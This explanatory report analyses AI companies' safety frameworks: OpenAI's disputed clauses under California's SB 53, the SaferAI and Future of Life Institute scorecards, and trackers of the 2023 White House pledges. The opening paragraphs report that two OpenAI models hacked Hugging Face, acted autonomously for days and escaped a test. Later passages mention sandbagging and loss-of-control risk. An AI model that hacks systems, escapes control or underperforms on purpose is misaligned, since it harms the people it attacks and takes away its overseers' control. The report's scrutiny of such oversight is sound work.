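The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His challenge was stronger than the one in February because it relied on OpenAI's own reading of the clause. It does not show that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

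The incident also raised a question about the Critical threshold. A model can reach it by exploiting unknown flaws, but these must be "of all severity levels". Johnston thought that the models had reached Critical on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. However, OpenAI's definition adds a second test after an "or", which a model meets if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal. The second test does not mention severity, so OpenAI could not show that the models fell short of Critical from the severity of the flaws alone. It could still dispute whether the strategy was new or the target hardened.

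In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes allegations of deceptive safety claims. As of early December, no court or official appears to have said which reading of the February clause is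 correct.

### The missing risk tiers

The second dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal framework under SB 53, in which the company rates risks by tier. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had released, in turn, a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them. The missing tier for loss of control stood out because OpenAI had been warning about that danger and its models had just escaped from a test.

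OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and its reports on GPT-5.6 and Astra had used the framework's categories.

The allegation combines a duty to assess the risks with a duty to publish the results, and the text treats the two differently. On assessment, OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". On its own, this qualifier would make it hard to call a missing tier a breach. But OpenAI also writes, without any such qualifier, that when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". A company could not do this review if it had never assigned a tier.

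OpenAI promises to publish less than the allegation implies. It says it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but it does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. Still, "these assessments" refers to the company's assessments of all the risks in the framework, and OpenAI writes elsewhere that it currently estimates the probability and severity of loss of control. If its reports contained nothing about that risk, the company would have failed to publish the promised details, whether or not it had to publish a tier. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they make under their frameworks.

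How serious the omission is depends on the category:

| Risk | What the framework contains | What a missing tier hides |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers, with the top two close to High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework | Little, because readers can translate the published rating |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers, with the top two close to the older biological levels | Little for biology, more for nuclear and radiological risks |
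| Harmful manipulation | No table of tiers | Nothing, because OpenAI had set no tiers to assign |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | A good deal, because the older framework has no matching scale |

The Midas Project's case is therefore strongest on loss of control and weakest on manipulation. Even on loss of control, OpenAI could point to material under other headings. The new framework lists self-improvement and deception among the sources of loss of control, and OpenAI's system cards have covered both. For example, the GPT-5.3-Codex card has sections on self-improvement and on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in tests. An auditor would have to check whether the later cards contain enough on these subjects to count as "details", a word OpenAI does not define.

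OpenAI's reply does not answer this point. The company chose the newer document as its legal framework, so following the older one is a defence only where the two overlap.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI paper by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (October 2025), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks measured risk against competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table compares four of these frameworks as they stood then. Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

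| Company and version | What must be true of other models | Effect on the company | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | It "might decide to lower" its own safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to act |
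| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this | It "could adjust" its safeguards | No meaningful increase in overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival; share supporting information |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Its recommended security levels "may be adjusted" | None stated in the clause |
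| Meta, February 2025 | The threat could occur without Meta's model | The model does not meet the critical threshold | None, because the comparison is part of the definition |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the four. OpenAI has to wait until a rival has acted, while Anthropic could respond to a rival that was "on track" to pass a threshold. But OpenAI assesses for itself whether the overall risk would rise. It also promises only to stay more protective than the rival, so the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the less OpenAI has to do. If the rival has none, almost any safeguard would be enough.

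Meta's clause is easier to overlook than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Those two companies would first find that a model had crossed a threshold and then decide to relax the safeguards, which gives outsiders a decision to look for. Under Meta's definition, a rival's release could mean that Meta's model never crosses the threshold, so Meta would have no exception to invoke and no change to announce. Microsoft and Amazon also build the comparison into their assessments, by asking how much a model adds to the tools already available, and a reader who searched only for exceptions would miss both Meta's clause and theirs.

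A serious argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards against a particular attack may prevent very little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable model that helps with it. The safeguards still take money and time, and a careful company that adopts them alone may fall behind a careless one. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it wrote that the added risk from lowering its own safeguards would be "small".

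Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely know enough to rely on this reasoning. It would have to establish that the rival's model was as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards to match would not add meaningfully to the total risk. Companies have trouble judging how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company may also underestimate a rival's safeguards because rivals keep some of them secret.

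The total risk of misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions. The reasoning is even weaker for accidents, because each additional unsafe model exposes more people to risk. In their example, a model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2 percent.

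Even accurate judgements could lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", as one company after another relaxes its safeguards slightly. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

These points support a narrow exception rather than none. Google DeepMind's clause covers the security of model weights, and a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is free to download. The EU's Code of Practice appears to allow a similar comparison with openly available models for security measures, but it is unclear whether the comparison can be used for other safeguards. OpenAI's clause applies to every tracked category, including AI self-improvement, where a rival's recklessness gives the company much less reason to relax its own controls. An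 auditor should check which risks such a clause covers as well as how many conditions it has.

### Where close reading misleads

Close reading works best on documents whose drafters chose each word with care. Companies often write frameworks more loosely. Part of the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex was that OpenAI's reading would leave the appendix entry on "lack of autonomous capability" with almost no use. That same entry contains an obvious pasting error, because a definition of value alignment appears in the middle of it and then again in its proper place. OpenAI also calls the appendix "illustrative". An argument from redundancy is weaker when the drafters repeated themselves by accident. (The legal framework is not free of slips either, since OpenAI claims in it to have incident response "27/7/365".)

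How someone reads a disputed clause can also depend on their interests. OpenAI wanted to release a product, while the Midas Project and Encode campaign for stricter oversight. Agreement among critics who have read one another's posts is not independent confirmation. An auditor could give the clause to several lawyers without naming the company or describing the dispute, and ask each to write what would trigger the safeguards. If most of them left out long-range autonomy, that would be better evidence about the wording than the public statements are. If they disagreed, OpenAI's claim of ambiguity would look more credible.

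A reader who concentrates on the clause may also overlook what the company did. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, and the system covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools. This is more than a reader would expect from a company that considered itself exempt, but still less than the clause would have required, because monitoring after the fact cannot stop a model in the middle of an action.

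### What interpretation can settle

Some of the rules courts use to choose between readings of a document help here. Judges generally read a clause in the context of the whole document, avoid readings that make words redundant, and give a specific provision priority over a general one. These rules make it hard to defend weak arguments, such as the claim that the severity condition governs both halves of the Critical definition, or that OpenAI promised a manipulation tier when it had set none.

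Other rules favor opposite sides. In contract law, a court may interpret ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI. When the state seeks a penalty, a company can argue that it had no fair warning of what the rule required. The outcome depends on whether a court treats a framework more like a contract, a regulation or a public statement. No court appears to have decided that for SB 53.

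The question for the court also depends on the legal claim. If the state alleges that OpenAI broke its framework, the court has to decide what the framework required. If the state alleges that OpenAI misled people, how readers understood the text matters more. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the wording "could give the impression" that any High cyber rating would trigger the safeguards. This does little to show that OpenAI broke the clause, but it could help show that the clause was misleading, subject to the company's defence that it acted reasonably and in good faith.

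Outside readers cannot establish some of the facts. OpenAI stated its intended meaning on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, when it already had a reason to prefer the narrower reading. Drafts and messages from early 2025, when it was writing the clause, would be much better evidence of what it meant. Internal reports on the model would show whether anyone had applied the clause before the release and found it inconvenient. The Attorney General can demand these records, and a court can decide what they prove.

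## Scorecards that grade the written frameworks

Close reading can establish what one clause requires, but it is too slow for comparing all twelve published frameworks, which together run to more than 100 pages. The usual quicker method is a scorecard, which rates every company on the same rubric, a fixed list of criteria with rules for awarding points.

GovAI's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was an early proposal. It offered governments, academics and civil society seven criteria for judging a framework, each graded from A to F. These criteria are broad and leave a lot to the grader's judgment. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, later divided the task into 65 narrow criteria. It applied them in the study by Stelling and colleagues that found so many discretion clauses about pausing development.

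### From a sentence to a score

Scorers first choose an ideal to compare frameworks against. Stelling and colleagues took theirs from a 2025 paper by Campos and co-authors, which adapts risk management standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this ideal, a company states the most risk it will accept, preferably in numbers. The study's glossary gives the example of less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The company then sets its thresholds and safeguards to keep the risk below that limit.

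Next, the scorers break the ideal into criteria they can mark one at a time. Three of the criteria on risk tolerance concern its content: whether the company describes an unacceptable outcome for each risk, whether it attaches a probability to it, and whether it puts both severity and probability into numbers. Two more concern how the company arrived at its tolerance.

The scale has seven marks. A framework gets 0 percent if it doesn't mention the subject, 10 percent for only acknowledging it, 25 percent for a partial treatment and 50 percent for a moderate one with important gaps. The three highest marks are 75, 90 and 100 percent. Discretionary wording ("we may consider") earns less than a firm promise ("we will").

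For example, OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes figures for casualties and economic damage, scores 50 percent on the first criterion. It scores only 10 percent on the second, because OpenAI does not say what probability of such harm it would accept, and 0 percent on the third.

The last steps are weighting and aggregation. The three criteria count equally, so OpenAI averages 20 percent. That average makes up 80 percent of the mark for setting a risk tolerance. The two criteria on process make up the rest, and OpenAI gets 0 on both, which leaves it with 16 percent. Setting a tolerance counts for 35 percent of the dimension called risk analysis and evaluation, and turning the tolerance into thresholds, where OpenAI gets 34 percent, counts for 65 percent:

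0.35 × 16 + 0.65 × 34 = 27.7, or about 28 percent

This dimension is one of four that count equally towards the total. Everything OpenAI wrote about its risk tolerance contributes 1.4 of its 33 points.

Averaging the scores assumes that the step from 25 to 50 percent is equal to the step from 50 to 75, although the marks are labels for verbal descriptions. It also assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, xAI and NVIDIA both total 16 percent, but xAI gets 22 percent for identifying risks and 5 percent for treating them, while NVIDIA gets 14 percent for each.

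### What SaferAI's study found

The study covers the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul pledge to publish a framework. It marks each company on 65 criteria, giving 780 marks in total. One researcher gave the initial marks for three of the dimensions and a second marked governance. Two others then reviewed all the marks for consistency between companies. The researchers published more than 100,000 words of reasoning, with the quotation each mark is based on and suggestions for improvement.

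Risk identification covers how a company finds and models dangers. Analysis and evaluation covers its risk tolerance and thresholds, treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who decides, who can object and what the company discloses. The table gives the percentage scores from the March 2026 version of the study.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Total |
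|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 | 33 |
| G42 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 24 |
| Meta | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 28 | 13 | 7 | 18 |
| Amazon | 21 | 23 | 16 | 11 | 18 |
| xAI | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Magic | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Naver | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
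| Cohere | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 20 | 21 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| Best provisions combined | 75 | 54 | 39 | 47 | 54 |

Some of the most useful results are gaps that all the companies share. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. The median score for measures against a model that escapes its developer's control was 6 percent.

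The rubric also shows differences in strength that a yes-or-no comparison misses. METR lists Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues gave its halting policy 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for OpenAI's and Meta's.

Some of the best provisions came from less prominent companies. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the top mark. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, was the only one with a dedicated risk committee at management level. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from such provisions. They also suggest that companies with weaker models can make ambitious promises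 more easily because they are under less pressure to act on them.

The last row of the table describes an imaginary framework that combines the highest mark any company earned on each criterion, using the usual weights. It scores 54 percent, three times the median. (The figure is 51 percent in the study's conclusion but 54 in its abstract and results, which matches the average of the four dimension scores.) Stelling and colleagues take this to mean that companies could score much higher by copying one another. That is probably right, though 54 percent may be a little generous, because the highest of twelve marks will sometimes reflect lenient scoring, and a provision that works at one company may not suit another.

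The differences between the dimensions are more informative than the total. In governance, the combined score is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent, so good provisions exist but most companies haven't adopted them. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and board risk committees. In analysis and evaluation, even the combined score is 39 percent, possibly because nobody yet has a good way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

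### Which versions the scores describe

The scores apply to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's from April 2025, xAI's from August 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the study, and the researchers scored the changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the top-scoring document on 24 February 2026, before the March version of the study came out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the four other leading developers had also published or updated frameworks by June, so other rows may be out of date too. OpenAI's April 2025 framework still appeared to be in force in early December. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, and they are the better source for comparing companies now.

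Anthropic's revision tests the rubric because it removed the company's promise to pause. A policy on halting development counts for 3.25 percent of the total score (20 percent of a heading worth 65 percent of one dimension), and Anthropic had half marks for it. With everything else unchanged, dropping the promise completely would have lowered the company's score by about 1.6 points. That would have put OpenAI first, but it is a small penalty for removing one of the most consequential sentences in the policy. Three criteria on company culture together count for 2.5 percent, nearly as much as halting.

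In version 3.0, Anthropic also added public roadmaps and regular risk reports, both of which GovAI hopes other companies will adopt, and sections on external review of those reports. The new version could therefore have gained points on transparency and outside scrutiny while losing points on halting. A reader who saw only the new total might not notice that Anthropic had removed the pause commitment.

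Stelling and colleagues also had to choose between Anthropic's two documents, and they scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the Frontier Compliance Framework. This is a reasonable choice for a study of good practice, but it means the highest score went to a document that, on Anthropic's reading of the law, nobody outside the company could enforce.

### What the weights decide

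Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes entirely from governance. With the four dimensions weighted equally, Anthropic averages (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or about 34 percent, and OpenAI averages (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 4, or about 33 percent. The next table leaves out governance and averages the other three.

| Company | Four equal dimensions | Without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 33 |
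| G42 | 24 | 20 |
| Meta | 21 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 23 |

Without the governance dimension, OpenAI moves into first place, G42 falls from third to fifth, and Meta and Google DeepMind tie. OpenAI also leads if governance is kept but counts for less than about 19 percent of the score, with the other three dimensions sharing the remaining weight equally.

A company can describe an impressive set of committees without saying whether its safeguards work, which is a reason to give governance less weight. But a strict threshold may achieve little if nobody has the authority to enforce it. Stelling and colleagues set the weights by their own judgement of what matters for managing risk, and other experts could reasonably have chosen different ones.

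Changing a single mark can also change the ranking. Coverage of the risks described in the research literature counts for 5 percent of the total score, and Anthropic got 50 percent on it. If it had got 25 percent, it would have lost 1.25 points and fallen to second place. Stelling and colleagues say that the boundaries between marks are not always sharp, and give the one between 25 and 50 percent as an example.

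Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places no matter which of the four dimensions is left out. One can therefore safely say that their frameworks scored well above the rest, but not that Anthropic's was better than OpenAI's. A scorecard could show this by publishing each company's range of scores under several plausible weightings.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. The summer edition, published in July 2026, appears to be the latest as of early December. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered.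 Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew.

The Future of Life Institute let its experts weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. It averaged their grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

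Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's grade appeared to fall from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its new score was 2.28, only 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. The Institute's report also gives the new grade inconsistently, as a C in the table of results and a C+ in the text underneath.

Discretionary weights let an expert mark a company down heavily for one serious flaw, whereas a scorer using SaferAI's rubric can deduct only the points assigned to that criterion. The reviewers could also consider a company's record. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier promises to pause, and one argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. However, the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed or repeat the kind of calculation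 that shows how close Anthropic and OpenAI are in SaferAI's study.

On safety frameworks alone, the panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. This order is close to SaferAI's but does not independently confirm it, because the Institute used SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators for this domain and SaferAI supplied much of the underlying evidence, though the panel did all the grading.

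The panel also graded companies that had no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, partly for having dedicated safety teams and for signing relevant commitments. xAI, which had published a framework, was graded only one step higher. Readers who use the grades to judge frameworks therefore need to check that the company has one.

Some indicators in other domains reflect the Institute's own priorities. Under information sharing, the Institute counts whether a company completed its survey and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. Opponents of the ban could reasonably object that the endorsement indicator measures agreement with a policy position. The domain grades are therefore better than the overall grade for comparing what companies have promised.

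### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that was last updated in September 2025, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The scales are unrelated, so Google DeepMind's matching scores are a coincidence, but the near tie between the companies on one scorecard and the 15-point gap on the other need explaining.

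The scorecards' results differ mostly because they count different evidence. AI Lab Watch looks at what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, and Stelling and colleagues note that other assessments give credit for safety research and for model cards, the reports that accompany a release. SaferAI counts only what a company promises in its framework. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google scored fairly low in an earlier round, despite doing some good safety research, because it made few solid commitments in its policies.

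The marks on particular subjects, in percent, show where each framework was stronger.

| Subject | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the outcomes it will not accept | 75 | 10 |
| Monitoring for new risks after release | 63 | 10 |
| A policy for halting development | 50 | 10 |
| Modelling how a risk could lead to harm | 41 | 13 |
| Covering the risks in the literature | 25 | 75 |
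| Setting security standards for each threshold | 38 | 63 |
| Measures against loss of control | 8 | 22 |

Meta listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and published scenarios that could lead to them. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part. It also wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". But it covered more kinds of risk than Meta and linked its thresholds to published security levels.

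The difference in evidence explains only part of the disagreement between the scorecards. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for their frameworks, although it graded that domain on SaferAI's four dimensions. It considered Meta's framework relatively comprehensive, but found that the trigger for safeguards was "set too high" and that it was unclear who made decisions. The experts apparently gave more weight to those flaws than SaferAI's formula did. By summer the gap had narrowed to a C and a C-, after Meta published a more detailed framework.

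SaferAI's scores are more relevant to questions about a company's promises, while AI Lab Watch's were more relevant, at least until September 2025, to questions about its safety work as a whole. An average of the two would not be a useful measure of either.

SaferAI has also changed which evidence it uses. Its first ratings, in October 2024, drew on all public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence to frameworks because a research paper might describe an experiment the company had since abandoned, and because counting every publication favours companies that publish a lot. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in SaferAI's 2025 ratings than in 2024. Some of that decline may come from the narrower evidence rather than weaker policies.

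### Where the scores mislead

A company can earn marks for describing a process that would not work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a company that scores well for defining a threshold but sets it too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The Future of Life Institute's panel made much the same complaint about Meta. Stelling and colleagues reply that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards perform as intended, which outsiders don't have. Outsiders do need that evidence to judge a security system, but they need it less to judge a threshold, whose wording anyone can read. A rubric could include a criterion for whether a threshold would apply early enough.

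The marks for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group show how a rubric can split a weakness between criteria. OpenAI got 90 percent for having a committee that advises management on risk. It got 50 percent on a separate criterion, whether anyone can challenge management, and the researchers cited the sentence that lets Leadership decide without the group. Both marks are defensible, but the two criteria have equal weight, so OpenAI gains more points for having the committee than it loses for not giving it a veto. Coggins and colleagues gave the sentence about Leadership much more importance when they coded the framework by hand.

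The rule on discretionary wording is also hard to apply evenly. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues call this heavily hedged, yet they gave xAI's halting policy 50 percent, the same mark they gave OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development". They deducted points from OpenAI for not covering how to withdraw models already in use, so the two policies may have lost marks for different reasons. A reader who saw only the marks would still think the promises were equally firm.

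Scoring is difficult partly because it takes judgement. The researchers reviewed one another's marks until few disagreements remained, but they do not report how often they agreed beforehand. Reviewers who can see a colleague's mark may also be influenced by it. Publishing the quotations and reasoning is a good remedy because it lets anyone dispute a mark. It would be better still if a second team scored a sample from the same quotations, with the company names removed, and reported how often it agreed with the first.

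Publishing the reasoning behind the marks also lets readers find mistakes. The study's text gives Google DeepMind 75 percent for monitoring whether its safeguards still work, but the full table of marks gives it 50 percent. The higher mark would add about half a point to the company's total, which is only about one point below Meta's.

Another objection is that a young industry will score badly against the standards of aviation and nuclear power. Those industries have had decades to develop their standards, and their regulators can draw on long records of accidents and failures. Some of their practices may also not transfer to AI. Stelling and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark because regulators and investors may come to expect similar assurance from AI companies. They also cite the combined score of 54 percent as evidence that companies could do much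 better now.

This reply works for the first 54 points but not for the other 46, because no company has yet shown that it can earn them. For example, all twelve companies scored 0 on the criterion for expressing risk tolerance fully in numbers. A criterion like this lowers every total without affecting the order, so the differences between companies are more meaningful than the absolute scores. Anthropic's score of 34 percent does not mean that its framework is one-third as good as it should be.

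Companies may also write their frameworks to score well, and Stelling and colleagues recognise that a public rating could encourage strong promises made mainly for reputation. The fines under SB 53 discourage such promises, but a company with two documents can score well and limit its exposure to fines by putting its firmest wording in the voluntary one. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but answer that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable in this way. This answer would be more convincing if scorecards rated the document that creates the liability, or at least showed its score next to the voluntary document's.

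SaferAI also has a conflict of interest. It helped to write G42's framework, which it then ranked third, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's and ahead of those of much larger developers. G42 got 90 percent for its risk committee, outside audits and whistleblower protections. The study discloses SaferAI's role in its notes, and G42's total of 24 percent doesn't suggest favouritism. The scores could still be biased, because people who help to draft a framework tend to include practices they believe in, described in terms they recognise, and their own rubric rewards those practices and terms. Stelling and colleagues do not report having anyone outside the team score G42's framework. An independent scorer could do so from the published quotations by checking only 65 of the 780 marks.

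## Trackers that compare promises with public conduct

SaferAI's rubric gives a company marks for promising an annual outside audit, even if no audit takes place. A commitment tracker records whether the company then kept, missed or rewrote the promise. Most trackers rely on public evidence, so they can include only conduct that a company has disclosed or an outsider has noticed.

### The White House pledges as 480 yes-or-no questions

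Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the eight pledges of 2023 against the public record of all 16 companies that signed them. They split the pledges into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the pledges, and answered yes or no on each indicator for each company, giving 480 answers. For instance, they split the pledge to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits which staff can access the weights.

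The researchers accepted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that a company could control its own score by deciding what to disclose. Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions, giving a source and a quotation for each answer, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic got 80 percent, Google 77 percent and Microsoft 73 percent. Apple, which signed a year after the first seven companies, got 13 percent. The preprint by Wang and colleagues and the journal's web page both give the average as 52 percent, but the abstract of the published paper gives 54 percent. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion, as the company scores in the published version add up to 252 of 480 points, or 52.5 percent.

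The worst result was for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies got nothing. (The published paper also gives 22.9 percent in one place, but the companies' individual scores imply 8 points out of a possible 48, which is 17 percent.)

### What the points measure

The eleven companies that scored zero may still protect their models. Only the sixth of the eight pledges obliges a company to publish anything, and a company with excellent security that keeps the details private gets the same zero as a company with no security at all. There are good reasons to keep such details from thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that at least one company earned a point on each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker. That is a fair argument for more disclosure, but it also means that the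 17 percent partly measures secrecy. Some of the signatories also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect.

The watermarking pledge has the opposite problem. It covers audio and images generated by a company's models, and by the researchers' count only eight of the 16 companies had such models. The other eight still received all four points, in many cases only because they had nothing to label. Watermarking therefore looks like the industry's best-kept promise, with an average score of 92 percent. Removing those 32 points from both the points earned and the points available would lower the overall average to 49 percent (220 out of 448). Anthropic, whose models produced text, would drop from 80 percent to 77 percent, almost level with Google.

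A company also keeps its point if it does something that works against the pledge. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child abuse. Wang and colleagues note that the end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they did not deduct the point. They considered "protecting children" too vague to support a stricter standard, so they gave credit for any constructive step. To deduct points, they would have had to decide how much harm cancels how much help, and the White House text gives no way to do that. Even so, a reader who sees the 1 in that cell will probably think it shows more than that Meta took at least one constructive step.

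Vague pledges are hard to score even when the facts look simple. A year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch pointed out in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's programme of rewards for reporting flaws did not cover issues with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both points for the pledge on reporting flaws. The programme may have changed in between, or they may have applied a looser standard. Stein-Perlman himself said that a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies", because the pledge requires so little.

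The two scorers gave the same answer in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6 percent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it looks less impressive on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. If both scorers awarded a point about half the time, which fits the final average, they would have agreed by chance in half the cases:

kappa = (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.51

Researchers usually call a kappa of that size moderate. The team had to settle 117 answers by discussion, and each of the top three companies is only one answer ahead of the next. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is therefore reliable, but the order of the top four companies is not.

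The scores also can't show what the pledges changed. All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. All 16 got another for taking part in a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the pledges.

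### Asking the companies directly

A tracker can reduce the problem of undisclosed compliance by asking companies what they have done. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, did this for an accord on AI-generated deception in elections. Twenty-seven technology companies signed the accord, which has eight commitments, at a security conference in Munich in February 2024. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) combines companies' replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, updates they posted on the accord's website, and replies to the Center's own request, which it sent to all 27 signatories in December 2024. Twelve signatories answered the Center, and 85 percent gave the senator some information.

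The Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or "failure to report/no progress". It also used a "not applicable" category, which the study of the White House pledges lacked, so having no policy on deceptive content did not count for or against Arm, which designs processors. But the lowest rating did not distinguish companies that did nothing from companies that did not reply.

The other ratings are generous. According to the methodological appendix of the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers assumed good faith and did not check companies' answers against outside information. They also kept only each company's best rating across the three sets of answers. A "met" rating therefore means that a company described convincing steps, and the Center adds the label "per self-report".

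Some of the replies show that asking companies directly can yield little useful information. The Center had also asked companies about the White House pledges and suggested that they respond to each numbered commitment. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon twelve days after the deadline, began with the company's eight dimensions of responsible AI and did not follow the numbering. Google followed it and, under the pledge on model weights and insider threats, wrote that it stores its models within its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework. It also described an industry coalition it had helped to launch, but not a programme for detecting insider threats, which a tracker would have needed to know about.

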